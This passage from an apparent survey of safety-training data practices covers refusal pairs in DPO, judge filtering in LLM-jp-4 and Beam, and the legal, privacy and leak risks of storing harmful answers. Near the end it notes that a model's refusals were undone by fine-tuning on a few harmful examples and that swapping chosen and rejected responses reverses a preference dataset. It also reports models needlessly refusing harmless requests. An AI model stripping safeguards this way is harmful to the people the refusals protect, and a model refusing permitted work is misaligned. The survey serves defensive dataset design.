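*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. For the chosen responses in safety pairs, the researchers compared refusals written by people with refusals from the model itself, which they instructed to refuse through the system prompt.

Li and colleagues report that human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while its own refusals didn't. They attribute this to the model giving the human wording a very low probability. This fits the mathematics of DPO, where the push on a chosen token is larger when its probability is low. But they give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also don't mention checking that the rejected response was harmful. If it was already a refusal,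 the pair would set one refusal against another, which can reduce refusals overall.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method for two Japanese models. The method samples four responses to each prompt, and a judge model scores them for safety from 1 to 5. The best response becomes the chosen one and the worst the rejected one, but only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst scores at least one point lower. The chosen response is thus always near the safe end of the scale, unlike in PKU-SafeRLHF. But a response that scores 4 can still be rejected if another scores 5, so "rejected" may again mean only slightly less safe.

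The developers also drop any pair in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning a preference for length. A detailed harmful answer would often exceed a short refusal by more than that ratio, so the rule may delete some of the clearest safety pairs. Safety pairs make up less than 1% of the preference data for either model.

The developers' SFT quality filters removed some safety data by accident. Another model had added written reasoning to 1,462 existing answers to safety prompts, at three levels of effort. The filters included a judge that kept only examples with full marks on five qualities, such as accuracy and detail. At medium effort 1,230 examples survived, but at high effort only 30 did. The developers partly made up for the loss by repeating the surviving safety examples 16 times.

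### Filtering first and penalising later

Reflection filtered the pretraining text for its open-weight model, Beam, but hadn't yet built filters for individual kinds of harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* explains how Reflection then trained a separate safety model to refuse.

Another model uses the company's safety policy to write several candidate answers to each request. A judge model discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and supervised fine-tuning uses only the rest. In longer conversations, the assistant's earlier turns may contain harmful text, but the loss covers only the last turn, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

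Reinforcement learning follows, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge fails an answer if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The developers drop tasks the model already handles reliably, so training concentrates on the ones it still gets wrong.

| Model | What the developers remove | How they still use bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | SFT responses that fail a safety check | As rejected examples for a reward model |
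| Index-1.9B-Chat | Low-scoring instruction examples | As the rejected half of DPO pairs |
| LLM-jp-4 | SFT examples without full marks | As the rejected half of DPO pairs |
| Beam | Sexual content and personal data in pretraining, and harmful SFT answers | As earlier turns outside the loss, and as failed attempts in reinforcement learning |

All four developers filter the text that the model learns to imitate, then use bad responses at a later stage to train the model not to produce them. Whether to keep or remove harmful examples therefore often depends on which training stage the data is for.

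Four developers work this way, but that doesn't mean the combination made their models safer, because a recipe changes many things at once and developers rarely train a second model with only one step changed. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own test and answers 81.5% of harmless ones, but those figures don't show what the pretraining filter contributed.

The comparisons that Reflection does report show that many other factors matter, so two developers could treat flagged responses identically and still release models that behave quite differently. Reinforcement learning raised the safety model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging it with the main model then reversed much of both changes. In an earlier version, increasing the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion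 weights nearly halved needless refusals with the same data and recipe.

Developers sometimes leave a training step out of the final recipe even though it worked. NVIDIA tried DPO with rejected responses in which the model called tools it didn't have. On a set of difficult science questions, the rate of such calls fell from 8.3% to 0.7% and accuracy rose by four percentage points. The released model doesn't use this training because reinforcement learning had achieved similar results.

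### Reasons to delete that don't depend on training results

Some material is illegal to possess, even if it might be useful as a negative example. US law (18 U.S.C. § 2252A) prohibits knowingly possessing child sexual abuse images. Large datasets can contain such images without their creators' knowledge. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found links to more than 1,000 confirmed cases in LAION-5B, a public index of about five billion images, and the dataset's creators took it offline.

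Text can also be illegal to hold. In England and Wales, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers documents likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, and section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 covers guidance on sexually abusing children. A flagged response could fall under either law even if a language model wrote it. Section 58 allows a defence of reasonable excuse and lists academic research as an example, but it doesn't mention commercial model training.

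A developer who finds apparent child sexual abuse material in a training set may have to do more than remove it. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online service providers to report such material when they become aware of it, and to preserve what they reported for a period. The developer should therefore get legal advice before destroying the material, and keep it out of training in any case.

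The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep data that identifies people, and gives those people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. If a flagged response contains someone's home address, penalising the response may make the model less likely to repeat the address, but the address stays in the developer's files. Labelling the response instead is riskier, because the model then trains on the address directly. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). Replacing personal details with placeholders often solves the problem and leaves the rest of the example usable.

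Checking flags by hand before penalising them requires someone to read the harmful text. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that exposure to disturbing content can cause lasting distress. Deleting everything above a classifier's threshold spares people most of this reading but loses more harmless text. For the most disturbing categories, that loss will often be worth accepting.

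A stored collection of harmful answers could also help an attacker. Qi and colleagues undid most of a chat model's refusals with a small set of harmful examples, and anyone can reverse a preference dataset by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Anthropic warns on its HH-RLHF page that supervised training on the preference data is likely to produce harmful models. The danger of a leak depends on the contents. Insults and crude compliance are already easy to find in public datasets, so leaking more of them adds little risk. A working protocol for a dangerous laboratory procedure, however, might be hard to find elsewhere.

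Developers can limit access to data without deleting all of it. The LLM-jp team assigns each dataset one of five levels, which determine whether the team may use the data for internal models, public models or search, and whether it may redistribute the data. The strictest level allows none of these. The team designed the levels for legal and licensing limits, but a developer could use similar ones for harmful text. A developer could also delete the harmful answers after training a reward model on them, and keep only the prompts, the type of harm and the refusals.
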